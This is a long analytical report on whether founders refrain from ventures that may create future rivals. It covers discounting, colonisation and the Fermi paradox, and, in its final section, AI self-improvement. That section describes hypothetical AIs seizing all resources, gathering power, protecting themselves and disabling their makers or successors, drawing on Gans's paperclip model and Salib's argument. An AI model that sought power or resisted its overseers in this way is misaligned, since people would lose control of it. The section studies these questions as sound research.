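# Whether the prospect of a future rival deters a beneficial venture

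## An early gain, a late loss and a rival of one's own making

Some ventures bring an early gain but may, much later, produce a rival strong enough to ruin whoever began them. A state that founds a colony gains land and trade, but its later generations may face an independent power across the sea. A rich country that opens its markets to a poor one gets cheap goods, but decades later the poor country may have the larger navy. A machine that builds a more capable machine gets help with its task, but may then be unable to stop the new machine from acting against it.

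A created rival is a party that exists, or is strong, because of a venture and that may later harm whoever began it. One view is that decision-makers who foresee a created rival will forgo the venture that would produce it. "The argument from anticipated rivalry" is this report's own label for that claim. Applied to space, the same reasoning would explain why a civilisation able to reach other stars might never settle them. The opposing view is that decision-makers routinely go ahead because the gain comes soon and the loss much later.

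### Will, rational and ought

"No sensible ruler would arm a future enemy" can be a forecast of what rulers will do, advice about what it is rational for them to do, or a reproach based on what they ought to do. People who argue about rivals of one's own making easily shift between these meanings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes descriptive decision theory, which studies what people will choose, from normative decision theory, which studies how they ought to be disposed to choose. In the orthodox normative theory, as the encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* presents it, whether a choice is rational depends on the agent's own values, decent or not. A king who cares nothing for what happens after his death can therefore rationally found a colony that will burn his great-grandson's capital.

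Whether the founder should establish the colony is an ethical question because the decision affects people whom his own calculation may leave out. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate over how to value future benefits, treats climate policy as an ethical matter for the same reason: the people who would pay for cutting emissions are mostly not the people who would benefit. When a founder creates a future rival, he takes the gain and his successors bear the loss. The people of the colony have interests too, and a founder who refrains may deprive them of a country.

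The dispute over created rivals is about what founders will do. Rationality might explain why they would refrain, since they may see that refraining serves their ends. This is a legitimate use of rational choice theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the theory may help to predict and explain behaviour or may advise people what to do, though both uses are controversial. But even if refraining is rational, we need separate evidence that founders will refrain. The standard theory still has wide support as a norm, but most specialists no longer accept it as an accurate description of how people choose.

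The French economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known counter-example in 1953. His first choice was between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. His second was between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so anyone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities and prefers the certain $1 million should also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million. Many people instead choose the certain $1 million in the first pair and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 17 of 29 subjects did so. A calculation of what would deter a consistent founder therefore may not show what deters real founders.

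### The decision rule

The danger depends on how bad the loss would be, how likely it is, and how far off it is. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 0.2 chance of losing 1,000 counts as a loss of 200. Losses are measured in units of value to the founder rather than in money, because ruin can be worse than any sum of money suggests.

Delay affects the decision through the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a decision-maker marks down future gains and losses. At a rate r, a gain or loss T years away counts for 1/(1 + r)^T of what it would count for today, and that fraction is the discount factor. The formula comes from a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), Samuelson didn't claim that people behave this way or that they should,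 but economists used the model both to describe people's choices and to prescribe them, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

With G for the early gain, p for the probability of the loss and L for its size, the venture goes ahead when

G > p × L × 1/(1 + r)^T.

Suppose a venture yields 10 now but creates a party that, with probability 0.2, inflicts a loss of 1,000 in 50 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the discount factor over 50 years is about 0.23 and the discounted expected loss is about 46, so a consistent decision-maker refrains. At 7%, the factor is about 0.034 and the discounted expected loss is about 7, so the decision-maker goes ahead. The gain equals the discounted expected loss at a rate of about 6.2%.

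| Discount rate | Discounted expected loss | Choice | Break-even delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 122 | refrain | 301 years |
| 2% | 74 | refrain | 151 years |
| 3% | 46 | refrain | 101 years |
| 5% | 17 | refrain | 61 years |
| 7% | 7 | go ahead | 44 years |

The last column gives the break-even delay, at which the discounted expected loss equals the early gain. A loss expected later than that does not deter the founder. At a 3% discount rate the break-even delay is about 101 years, so a founder who expects the loss in year 22 or year 90 refrains, while one who expects it in year 110 goes ahead. Greaves illustrates the general point with a graph showing that, at rates of 3% or more, anything over a century away keeps well under a tenth of its weight.

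The break-even delay grows slowly with the size of the catastrophe. Raising the loss tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, adds only 78 years to the delay at 3% and 34 years at 7%. Because discounting compounds, a founder who discounts at a constant positive rate will give no practical weight even to annihilation if it is far enough away. Other founders don't discount smoothly, but give no real weight to consequences beyond a certain time horizon. That horizon then determines their decision. A minister who looks ten years ahead approves the venture in the example at every rate in the table.

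*Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, a piece by the advocacy group EDGI, reports that the US government used discount rates of 3% for consumption and 7% for investment until a 2023 revision replaced both with 2%. The Office of Management and Budget withdrew that revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 guidance, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. An official who ran the example at both of the older rates would get opposite answers. The government chose these rates to judge regulations, though, and founders of colonies may not use anything like them.

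A founder applying the rule can mistakenly count the same doubt twice. Frederick and colleagues distinguish time preference, which is a preference for having utility sooner, from time discounting, which covers every reason for caring less about a later consequence, including uncertainty. In the example, the 0.2 already accounts for the founder's doubt about whether the rival will attack. If the founder also raises the discount rate because "who knows what they will be like in fifty years", the same doubt reduces the weight of the danger a second time.

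### Reasoning from the last step

To estimate the 0.2, the founder has to ask what the rival will want to do once it is strong, whereas one could estimate the chance of an earthquake by counting past earthquakes. The founder then works back from the answer to the present choice, which game theorists call backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a player who considers the responses and counter-responses that would follow each available move, sees where each sequence ends, and makes the move that leads to the best ending the other player will permit.

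Suppose a rich country is deciding whether to trade with a poor one. If it refuses, both stay at 0. If it trades, it gains 10, and fifty years later the partner, now powerful, chooses between peace, worth 50 to it, and attack, worth 60. The rich country reasons backward from that choice. The partner would attack, since it prefers 60 to 50, and the attack would cost the rich country 1,000. The rich country therefore compares a gain of 10 now with a certain loss of 1,000 in fifty years. Discounted to the present, that loss is about 228 at an annual rate of 3% and 34 at 7%, so the rich country refuses to trade at either rate. Both countries end with 0, although trade followed by peace would have given them 10 and 50. The partner would gladly promise peace at the outset, but it faces a commitment problem, because once it is powerful it would gain by breaking the promise.

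The founder usually does not know what the partner will prefer. If there is a one in five chance that the partner will value attack more than peace, p is 0.2 and the numbers in the table apply again. The deterrent is then much weaker, and at 7% it fails. The argument from anticipated rivalry is therefore strongest where founders can be nearly sure that the partner will prefer attack, and its force in practice depends largely on how sure real founders ever are.

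Backward induction also assumes that players know everything strategically relevant to their situation and use all of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Ordinary people often don't. In the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing the pot to the other player. A player who reasons back from the final round takes the larger share on the first turn. In experiments relatively few people do this, and players earn more as a result. People can learn such strategies by playing a game repeatedly, but no one has the chance to learn this way when helping a great power rise.

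### Why a rival is not a hazard

So far p and T have been fixed numbers, as they would be for a dam that may fail. A created rival, unlike a dam, chooses what to do. The founder can bargain with it, and it may strike first if it expects the founder to stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the contrast with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, rocks sometimes fall on another, and cobras live on the third. If rocks and snakes are the only dangers, the traveller estimates the odds and takes the safe bridge. If an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, the safe bridge becomes the obvious place for an ambush. That makes it dangerous and therefore a less obvious choice, and the argument keeps circling because the pursuer is reasoning about the traveller's reasoning.

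Terrorism researchers have studied the practical consequences the most. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to a formula that closely resembles the founder's rule and multiplies the probability of attack, the probability of success and the consequence. They describe an attacker who knows how the defender has ranked five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may not work, and makes the ranking wrong by choosing the middle one.

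An attacker can also learn. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, either would kill a million people if it succeeded, and the defender can guard heavily against one or lightly against both. Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and turns to A in the 40% of cases where it would not. Light protection against both then saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for guarding against B alone, even though B is more likely to succeed. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, likewise find that the best way to spread a limited defence budget depends on whether the threat comes from chance or an adversary.

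A founder has most reason to worry about the timing of the danger. Brown and Cox observe that a patient attacker waits for better odds. In the worked example, waiting makes the rival more dangerous but deters the founder less. If the rival waits thirty more years, until year 80, the probability of ruin doubles to 0.4. But at 3%, the discounted expected loss falls from 46 to about 38, because the extra discounting outweighs the doubled risk.

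Fear can also bring an attack forward. In Thomas Hobbes's account of life without government, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, two people who each suspect the other might cheat both have a reason to strike first, and both can see this. A founder who plans preventive action, meaning action against a party now because it may be stronger and dangerous later, gives the rival such a reason. Suppose the plan provokes an attack in year 30 instead of year 50, with the odds unchanged. At a discount rate of 7%, the present value of the expected loss rises from about 7 to 26, and the venture is no longer worth starting.

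The same responsiveness can help the founder. Unlike an earthquake, a rival may hold back because it would lose too much in a war or because the founder has given it enough to gain from peace. A founder who expects to keep the peace in these ways will set p well below what the rival's capacity for harm alone would suggest.

### Where the two views part

The disagreement between those who expect founders to refrain and those who expect them to go ahead comes down to four points.

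- **How the future is weighed.** A low discount rate and a long time horizon make a distant ruin count, and it is unclear that the people who take such decisions have either.
- **Whether the rival can be bound.** If treaties, payments or built-in limits would hold the rival once it is strong, the founder can take the gain and has little to fear.
- **How many parties decide.** A sole founder can prevent the rival by refraining, while one founder among several may expect somebody else to create it anyway.
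- **Whether the warning is believed.** A founder who puts the probability of betrayal near zero will go ahead at any discount rate in the table.

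## Why colonies might never be founded

The Milky Way holds about 250 billion stars, and most of its Earth-like planets are older than Earth. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites an estimate that even fairly slow ships could carry a species across the galactic disk in 50 million to a billion years, a short time in a galaxy about 10 billion years old. Yet astronomers have found no sign of another civilization. They call this mismatch the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

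One possible explanation is that advanced civilisations could spread but choose not to, because each colony would be a new rival. This is the purest form of the argument from anticipated rivalry. The founders in this debate have ample means, great foresight and very long lives, so if the prospect of a rival deters anyone, it should deter them.

### Bradbury's claim and Yudkowsky's six assumptions

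In November 2001 Robert Bradbury, who later co-wrote *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2005) with the astronomer Milan Cirkovic, argued on an internet mailing list that the energy needed for interstellar travel could hardly be what stopped a civilisation from founding colonies. An article under discussion there had put that energy at 1.5 × 10^26 joules. The sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 joules every second, so a civilisation that could collect its star's output would have enough for the trip in under half a second. Bradbury thought it far more likely that "colonization is frowned upon because colonies are likely to be competitors" (quoted in Hixson, *Macrolife*, 2001). In August, in *Re: Speculations about aliens* (2001), he had already suggested that a Matrioshka Brain, a computer large enough to use a star's whole output, might forbid interstellar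 colonisation once it dominated its solar system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, found Bradbury's claim interesting but probably wrong. He suspected Bradbury of projecting the wars of human tribes onto minds of every kind. But in his reply of 16 November, *Re: correction Fermi 2* (2001), he worked out what would have to be true for Bradbury to be right. Under his formal hypothesis, for all or virtually all superintelligences (minds far more capable than any human), the known harm of creating a distant "submind" exceeds the possible good of sending out a colony, so each one stays within some tight physical boundary. Yudkowsky listed six supporting assumptions.

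1. Matter and energy are not scarce. A benevolent mind would then explore only to rescue civilisations that have not yet built a superintelligence, and any other mind would have no reason to explore at all.
2. Nothing gets around the speed of light, not even a wormhole that travels with the colony ship.
3. A parent mind expects a distant offshoot to diverge until it is slightly worse than no offshoot. The offshoot may still cooperate, but it will compete, for instance by demanding a share of some resource that is unique in the universe.
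4. Other civilisations are unlikely enough to produce competitors of their own that the certain harm of making a colony outweighs the chance that the colony will find one of them in time.
5. Nobody can build a probe that deals with such civilisations without thinking for itself.
6. Offshoots split in their turn, so a single colony could lead to exponentially many competitors.

The argument that colonies might never be founded depends heavily on the abundance of matter and energy, which makes the founder's gain tiny. If a mind had a use for more matter, a colony could supply a whole star system's worth, and that would outweigh a slight divergence in aims. The argument depends equally on the mind preferring no offshoot to a slightly imperfect one, which makes sense only if the offshoot brings its parent almost nothing.

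These two assumptions are hard to reconcile, because if nothing is scarce, there is no obvious resource for parent and offshoot to compete over. Yudkowsky suggested a unique resource but did not say what it might be. Bradbury replied that he could think of only two resources, matter and energy, and that energy is plentiful between the stars.

The claim about probes matters too, since a founder who could send a tool instead of a mind would get the benefit without the rival. Yudkowsky thought the claim reasonable from a human point of view, but noted that it had to hold for every mind a superintelligence could build. He also doubted that the harm of a colony would outweigh the chance of finding a competitor early for the universe as a whole, though he thought it might if a mind considered one star system at a time. The other two assumptions matter less to the argument. The speed of light explains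 the delay but not why a colony would be hostile. Repeated splitting would multiply any loss from a single offshoot, but if one offshoot is a net benefit, a thousand may be as well.

Yudkowsky mainly doubted that minds would diverge. He saw no reason why a mind should fragment into hostile parts, or why a longer separation in time should make the fragmentation worse. Even if small differences in goals did build up, he expected the parent to regard the offshoot as a net gain. The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar complaint two years earlier in *Bradbury's Many Hypotheses* (1999), where he wrote that Bradbury was simply assuming it is very hard to create descendants with compatible goals.

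Bradbury discussed divergence the next day in a second message, *Re: correction Fermi 2* (2001). He argued that distant agents need freedom to decide, since a Mars rover that had to ask Houston which way to go round each rock would make slow progress. He then imagined a superintelligence whose solar system passes close to an unused one. It sends machines across to build a copy of itself, and at first the two share goals and a moral outlook. As the systems move apart, each copy produces new data faster than it has the resources to transmit, and when they next meet, perhaps a few billion years later, they are unlikely to recognise each other. The copying itself may also cause trouble, because a parent that keeps its valuable memories and hands over the rest creates a handicapped copy with reason to resent it. If the parent divides its memories equally, it risks creating something that could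 become more powerful than itself.

This explains divergence better than hostility. Bradbury conceded that a copy would probably start as a cooperator and remain one while resources lasted. He also said that none of this matters yet, because the universe still has so much unused material. The danger comes when material runs short in the very distant future, so a mind will refrain from founding a colony only if it barely discounts the future. At a discount rate of one-millionth of 1% a year, a loss a billion years away keeps about 1/22,000 of its weight. The argument might persuade Bradbury's superintelligences, which think in billions or trillions of years, but it has little bearing on kings or cabinets.

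Hixson raised a different difficulty. He wrote that once people live in space habitats with fusion power, some will head for the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the sun, because their beliefs are unpopular or because they want to escape a central government. There they would be in deep space, aboard what amounts to a starship, with little reason to do more than refuel. Unlike a single mind, which can simply decide against a colony, a civilisation with many members has to stop the ones who want to leave.

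### A government that forbids colonies

Hanson's later essay *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* suggests that a strong global government might stop colonies from being founded. It traces the growth of government from bands of foragers, which enforced norms on their members for at least a million years, to farming societies, which did the same on a larger scale, and then to modern states, which coordinate on many rules worldwide. Hanson thinks strong global government is likely to result over the coming centuries. He observes that people seldom want less government even where it keeps failing, citing the war on drugs.

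Such a government would manage economic competition, overpopulation and value drift, in which descendants' values gradually move away from their ancestors'. Hanson expects artificial life to greatly speed up natural selection within a few centuries. These problems would therefore become harder at about the time a government was strong enough to deal with them, and people would come to rely on its solutions.

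Those solutions would not apply to independent colonies. The colonies could let their populations grow very quickly and their values drift, and their businesses could outcompete industries at home. Their independence would also lower the status of central rulers. Those rulers would therefore want to keep colonies under tight control, but distance makes that very hard. A remote colony cannot wait for central approval of each decision, and its people cannot take part in the central government as equals without slowing its decisions.

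Hanson finally argues that one lasting failure can cancel every success, because a single colony that breaks away and keeps expanding can fill the space everyone else has left empty. Suppose each colony independently has a 1% chance of breaking away for good. The chance of keeping them all is about 90% with 10 colonies, 37% with 100, and 0.004% with 1,000. Rulers unwilling to give up their regulations may then be strongly tempted to ban colonies beyond some manageable distance.

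Hanson's argument assumes less than Yudkowsky's did. The colony doesn't have to attack anyone. It only has to live by different rules, and the rulers at home have to object to that. But the argument does require a world government, which doesn't exist, and that government has to last as long as the ban on colonies. His evidence is a trend in the size of human organisations. The only successful ban he mentions is hypothetical. He reasons that if aliens are behind some UFO sightings, they must have prevented their own expansion for millions of years.

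Hanson recognises that a civilisation kept at home by the ban would be at a great disadvantage when it met expansionist ones, which he calls "grabby" aliens. He is confident that such aliens exist and that humanity's descendants will meet them in roughly a billion years, if they last that long. But he suspects that people would care much less about so distant a danger than about more immediate concerns, and that they might deny it by stressing the lack of solid proof that such aliens will ever exist.

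Neglecting distant danger lets a short-sighted king found a colony, but it keeps Hanson's rulers at home. They see the threat to their regulations and ignore the invasion that colonies might have helped to repel. A high discount rate favours founding a colony when the benefits come before the costs, and discourages it when the order is reversed.

Patience can also either encourage or discourage founding colonies. Bradbury's superintelligence refrains from expanding because it foresees a distant shortage, but a government that cared as much about the distant future might expand because it foresaw the aliens. To predict what founders will do, we need to know how far ahead they look and which consequences they expect first.

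### War between the colonies

Phil Torres, who writes about threats to human survival, expects colonies to do worse than break regulations. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), a Nautilus article based on a paper in *Futures*, Torres argues that settlers on different worlds would evolve into different species, especially if they used technology to alter their bodies and brains. Each world's settlers would also develop their own languages, religions and politics, until the groups could barely understand one another's intentions.

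Distrust would then produce a security dilemma. One side arms for protection, the other mistakes this for preparation to attack and arms too, and the risk of war rises even if both want peace.

Within a country, a government can break this spiral, which is Hobbes's case for the state. Torres doubts that any government could do so between stars, because help would come far too late. A signal sent in 2018 to the planet Gliese 581 d, about 20 light years away, would arrive in 2038, and a ship leaving the same year at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive in 2098. Torres also doubts that deterrence would work. Among billions of species, a victim might not know whom to punish, and new weapons might leave it unable to retaliate. Even a peaceful species could then strike first out of fear, as in Hobbes's account.

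Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, similarly warns that settlers could return after a few million years with better technology or stronger forces and wipe out the civilisation that sent them. He grants that spreading out protects against a disaster in any one star system, but says that astronomical disasters are predictable, unlike the development of civilisations. He concludes that a civilisation would have reason to migrate all together or stay where it is. But an unpredictable danger isn't necessarily likely, and Harry doesn't estimate how often settlers would return to attack.

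The philosopher John Danaher examines the *Futures* paper's argument premise by premise in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). He takes its conclusion to be that colonists could not exclude the possibility of a catastrophic war, a weaker claim than that war is likely. Torres nevertheless recommends delaying colonisation, and writes "the longer the delay, the better". The step from that conclusion to the recommendation relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how probable that outcome is.

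Danaher objects that if far-fetched dangers were reason enough not to found colonies, they would rule out many ordinary activities too. He also questions why he should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. He thinks isolation would make war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about.

Cirkovic (2018) replied to Torres at greater length in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. Much of his case is about logistics. An interstellar expedition is slow and expensive, while the defenders have their forces and supplies at hand. If they become desperate, they can destroy most of what the attackers came to take. Plunder also makes little sense while the galaxy has billions of undefended stars. Cirkovic also considers weapons that could destroy a galaxy. He calculates that scattering the stars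 of the Milky Way would take more energy than converting 3,000 suns entirely into energy would release. This would take tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the enemy time to prepare.

Cirkovic is less convincing on motives. He traces war to natural selection and expects minds that are no longer biological to lose their desire for aggression and territory. But in Torres's account, the species that strikes first may do so only out of fear, and a mind with no biological past could make the same calculation.

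The case for restraint is strongest when a colony would be too far away to govern but close enough to attack its founder, and it isn't clear that any colony would be both. Cirkovic notes that messages cross the solar system in minutes or hours and reach nearby stars in years or decades, delays he compares with those of ancient empires. Colonies that close might be governable. He accepts that delays of thousands or millions of years could have some of the effects Torres describes, but a colony that remote would find it very hard to send an army.

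According to Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney warns that spacefaring societies could use asteroid-deflection technology to aim asteroids at the Earth. Gottlieb takes this risk seriously but compares it with the risk of staying on Earth. Bases across the solar system could intercept more natural asteroids, and sooner. People will also continue to modify their bodies whether or not anyone leaves the Earth.

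If some weapons could destroy a galaxy from anywhere inside it, distance would offer no protection. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space, as possible examples. JordanStone argues that with many independent actors and enough time, somebody would almost inevitably cause such a catastrophe unless an extremely effective government prevented it. The single failure Hanson describes would then end lives as well as regulations. Cirkovic, however, regards the idea that empty space is unstable as pure speculation.

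Cirkovic also denies that people can avoid the problem by staying at home. He argues that bodies, minds and cultures will diversify on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach, so anyone who fears diversity enough to forbid colonies ought to suppress it everywhere. He calls that conclusion repugnant, and asks whether King George would have been justified in denying the New England colonists representation if he had foreseen the wars to come. This is a strong moral objection to Torres, but it would not trouble Hanson's rulers, who already police drift at home.

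Torres's advice against colonising space explains an empty sky only if civilisations follow it. The argument in Nautilus also assumes that no other species can colonise the universe. Cirkovic replies that, without this assumption, a humanity that held back would leave the stars to somebody else and, on Torres's own account of weapons and fear, would be an easy target.

### Why one exception is enough

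Restraint can explain the silence by itself only if it holds for every civilisation that could have made itself visible. That is a demanding condition because expansion could take very little energy, according to calculations by Armstrong and Sandberg. They consider sending probes carrying self-copying machines, each weighing 30 grams, to every galaxy within reach. Even in the slowest of their cases for machines of that size, launching all the probes would take about six hours of the sun's energy. On the same assumptions, civilisations in about 2.57 million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light.

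Suppose one star in a billion produces an intelligent species, so the Milky Way has about 250. If each decides independently and has a 99% chance of never expanding, the chance that none expands is about 8%. For that chance to reach 50%, each species must be about 99.7% likely never to expand. If each of the 2.57 million galaxies has one civilisation, a 50% chance that none expands requires each to have no more than about a 1 in 3.7 million chance of expanding.

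Those figures hold only if the civilisations decide independently. Yudkowsky applied his hypothesis to virtually all superintelligences because he was looking for a reason that would persuade any sufficiently capable mind, much as a proof persuades any competent mathematician. If such a reason existed, 250 civilisations would refrain as reliably as one. Bradbury's own doubts about divergence suggest that he had not found it.

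Restraint could also explain part of the silence if civilisations are rare. Three civilisations that each have a 90% chance of refraining from founding colonies will all refrain 73% of the time, but then the rarity of civilisations explains most of the silence.

Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, applies similar reasoning to humanity's future. None of the more than 10^20 old stars in view has given rise to a visible interstellar civilisation, so one or more obstacles must prevent this around nearly all of them. If even a tenth of that obstruction, measured in powers of ten, still lies ahead of humanity, it reduces the odds by a factor of more than 100, and humanity's descendants have less than a 1% chance of starting a wave of colonisation. For restraint alone to make the chance this low, they would have to be more than 99% likely to keep trying to prevent colonisation forever, and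 to succeed.

Every group within a civilisation also has to refrain from colonising. Armstrong and Sandberg name several that might not, including utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe, space enthusiasts such as members of the British Interplanetary Society, and certain religious groups. Criminals or oppressed minorities might leave to escape, travelling too fast to be caught. As a civilisation's energy supply grows, such groups come closer to being able to launch probes on their own.

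Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a dominant group that wanted to prevent rivals from settling the universe would do best to get there first and station "police probes" across most of it. Fear of creating rivals would then be a reason to expand. A civilisation in full control of its own members might do the same to keep outsiders from taking the territory.

Police probes could also be hard to detect, so a quiet sky does not prove that everyone has stayed at home. One early civilisation might have programmed its probes to stop all later ones from expanding, in which case a single civilisation's decision would explain the silence. But that civilisation would have to rely on its probes for billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilisation might be able to keep its distant colonies to a common purpose, because probes sent straight to their destinations need at most two rounds of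 colonisation, which leaves little opportunity for drift. A founder who could make agents that loyal would have little reason to fear its colonies.

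## Why a machine might not build a stronger machine

The same question of loyalty arises when a machine builds another machine. Yudkowsky's 2001 hypothesis assumed that even superintelligences would expect their offshoots to diverge. The economist Joshua Gans later built a similar assumption into a formal model, the only version of the argument from anticipated rivalry in this debate with a proof.

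The model is based on a story that the philosopher Nick Bostrom told in 2003. Somebody programs a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. It doesn't want to dominate anyone, but it can use everything people own. The people who switched it on face a control problem, which is the difficulty of keeping an agent from acting against a less powerful maker. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) asks whether the paperclip AI would face the same problem if it built a stronger machine to help it. *AI & Society* published a version of the paper in 2026.

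### An economy where the stronger take

Gans borrows a model of a "jungle" economy from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, in which anyone can take everything a weaker party holds. The stronger party loses nothing by taking, and the weak cannot band together. People range in strength from 0 to 1, and each has some resources. An AI that is stronger than the strongest person and always has a use for more resources ends up with everything.

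A newly built AI would not be that strong, so Gans starts it at strength 0 and lets it use resources to become stronger. Each step up the line uses resources but lets the AI take what people at that level hold. Suppose people hold 100 units in all, spread evenly along the line, and reaching strength y uses 100y² units. The AI stops at strength 0.5, having taken 50 units and used 25, because the next step would use more than it brought in. If reaching strength y uses only 30y² units, every step brings in more than it uses, so the AI climbs to the top, takes all 100 units and has 70 left for paperclips. The resources for each step must also come from what the AI has already taken from weaker people, so the first step must require none.

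In that version the AI grows stronger simply by spending. Gans then adds two assumptions about how an AI improves.

1. An AI can improve only by switching on one or more other AIs with specialised goals.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The case for specialists is the long-standing case for dividing labour, which Charles Babbage extended to mental work in 1832. One specialist might research how to turn wood into metal for paperclips. Another might attack and pull down buildings for their metal. Gans counts the first as research and the second as gaining power.

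### Why the specialist stays off

In Gans's model, a maker who switches on an AI has a control problem when three conditions hold:

- the new AI and its maker have different interests;
- the new AI could use more resources than the maker and everyone no stronger than the maker hold between them;
- the new AI is stronger than its maker.

The maker then loses everything. People who switch on Bostrom's paperclip AI meet all three conditions, and so does a paperclip AI that switches on a power specialist. Gans's Proposition 3 is that, under the two assumptions, no AI with a goal other than power will switch on an AI that accumulates power.

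The proof works backward from what the specialist would do. Its only goal is power, so it would spend every resource it could get on gaining more. The paperclip AI has a strength of 0 and could not stop the specialist from taking its resources too. A rule that made the specialist hand over anything it did not spend on power would not help, because the specialist would spend everything. The paperclip AI would therefore make no paperclips with the specialist on and at least some with it off, so it leaves the specialist off.

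A research specialist, by contrast, cannot take anything by force, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The research specialist would not switch on a power specialist either, because it too would lose its resources. The paperclip AI therefore improves its methods through research and gets its materials through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that the AI's existence cannot make people worse off.

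The proposition does not cover an AI whose original goal is power, and people can build such an AI directly. Gans's column *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018) suggests that people who do so may be the greater threat.

### What the proof needs

Gans grants that an AI might gain power on its own, only more slowly than with a specialist. The first assumption rules this out by making the specialist the only route to power. If the slow route is open, the paperclip AI can take it without creating a rival, and the proof no longer shows that people are safe. The proof also fails if an AI can rewrite itself and still bind its later self to its original goal. Gans says that the paper cannot settle whether this is possible, and urges AI researchers and philosophers to concentrate on it.

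The second assumption requires research and power to be separate, but they may not be. A research specialist that found an efficient way to dissolve buildings into usable metal would have invented something close to a weapon, and the paperclip AI would have got it from a machine it had no reason to fear.

The specialist's goal also matters. Gans considers a paperclip AI that builds a specialist to gather resources and hand them over. He argues that the specialist could never be sure its work was finished and could not switch itself back on once it was off, so it would keep running and adding to its power in case its maker needed more. This would use up resources that could have become paperclips. The conflict of interest is real, but the loss is smaller than the one in the proof. A specialist that wasted half of what it seized would still deliver the other half, which might be far more than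 the paperclip AI could get by trading.

The proof also treats the specialist's disloyalty as certain. Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), an informal version of Gans's argument, says that the paperclip AI would have to be 100 percent certain that it could control what it made, or it would worry about improving in the wrong way. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short online version of the argument, likewise says the AI would refuse unless it could guarantee the outcome. But an AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips needs no guarantee. If a loyal specialist would multiply output by 1,000 and a disloyal one would cut it to zero, the AI should switch the specialist on whenever the chance of loyalty is better than 1 in 1,000.

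Finally, the model assumes that the AI loses everything as soon as it switches the specialist on. Suppose instead that the paperclip AI can make 100 paperclips a year forever without the specialist, or 1,000 a year for ten years with a specialist that then takes everything. An AI that gives every future paperclip equal weight leaves the specialist off. An AI with a discount rate above about 1.1% a year switches it on. When the gain comes before the loss, the machine's choice depends on its patience, as a king's does.

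### Copying a goal into a stronger machine

The law professor Peter Salib makes a broader argument that does not depend on Gans's specialists. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) starts from the usual reasons for thinking that very capable AI would endanger people. A very capable system can have any goal, and almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and to gather power and resources. Aligning a system, which means making its goals match its maker's, is also hard. This reasoning applies whether or not the maker is human, so an AI that builds a more capable AI runs the same risk that people run. Salib writes of an AI's "fears" but says that the argument requires only that systems act as if they had them.

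An AI that copies its own goal into its successor may still create a rival. People cannot copy their goals this way, because they cannot write them down exactly. Suppose a first AI has learned to maximise the paperclips that it makes itself. The same goal in a second AI refers to the second AI's paperclips, so the two compete for metal. Salib expects such self-referring goals to be common, since training usually has to reward a system for what that system does. A reward for every paperclip made anywhere in the world would teach it very little.

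The first AI could instead give its successor the same objective, the formula that training uses to score a system. Salib replies that a system may not learn to pursue its objective. A paperclip AI that spent its training bending wire might come to value bending metal. Its more capable successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would score higher on the shared objective, but it would divert metal from bending, so each AI would have a reason to disable the other.

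Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and they have observed it in small systems. In one experiment that Salib cites, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI in a virtual environment where keys were scarce, and rewarded it only for opening chests. When they put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. The experiment supports Salib's claim that learned goals can differ from the trained objective, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a successor would attack its maker.

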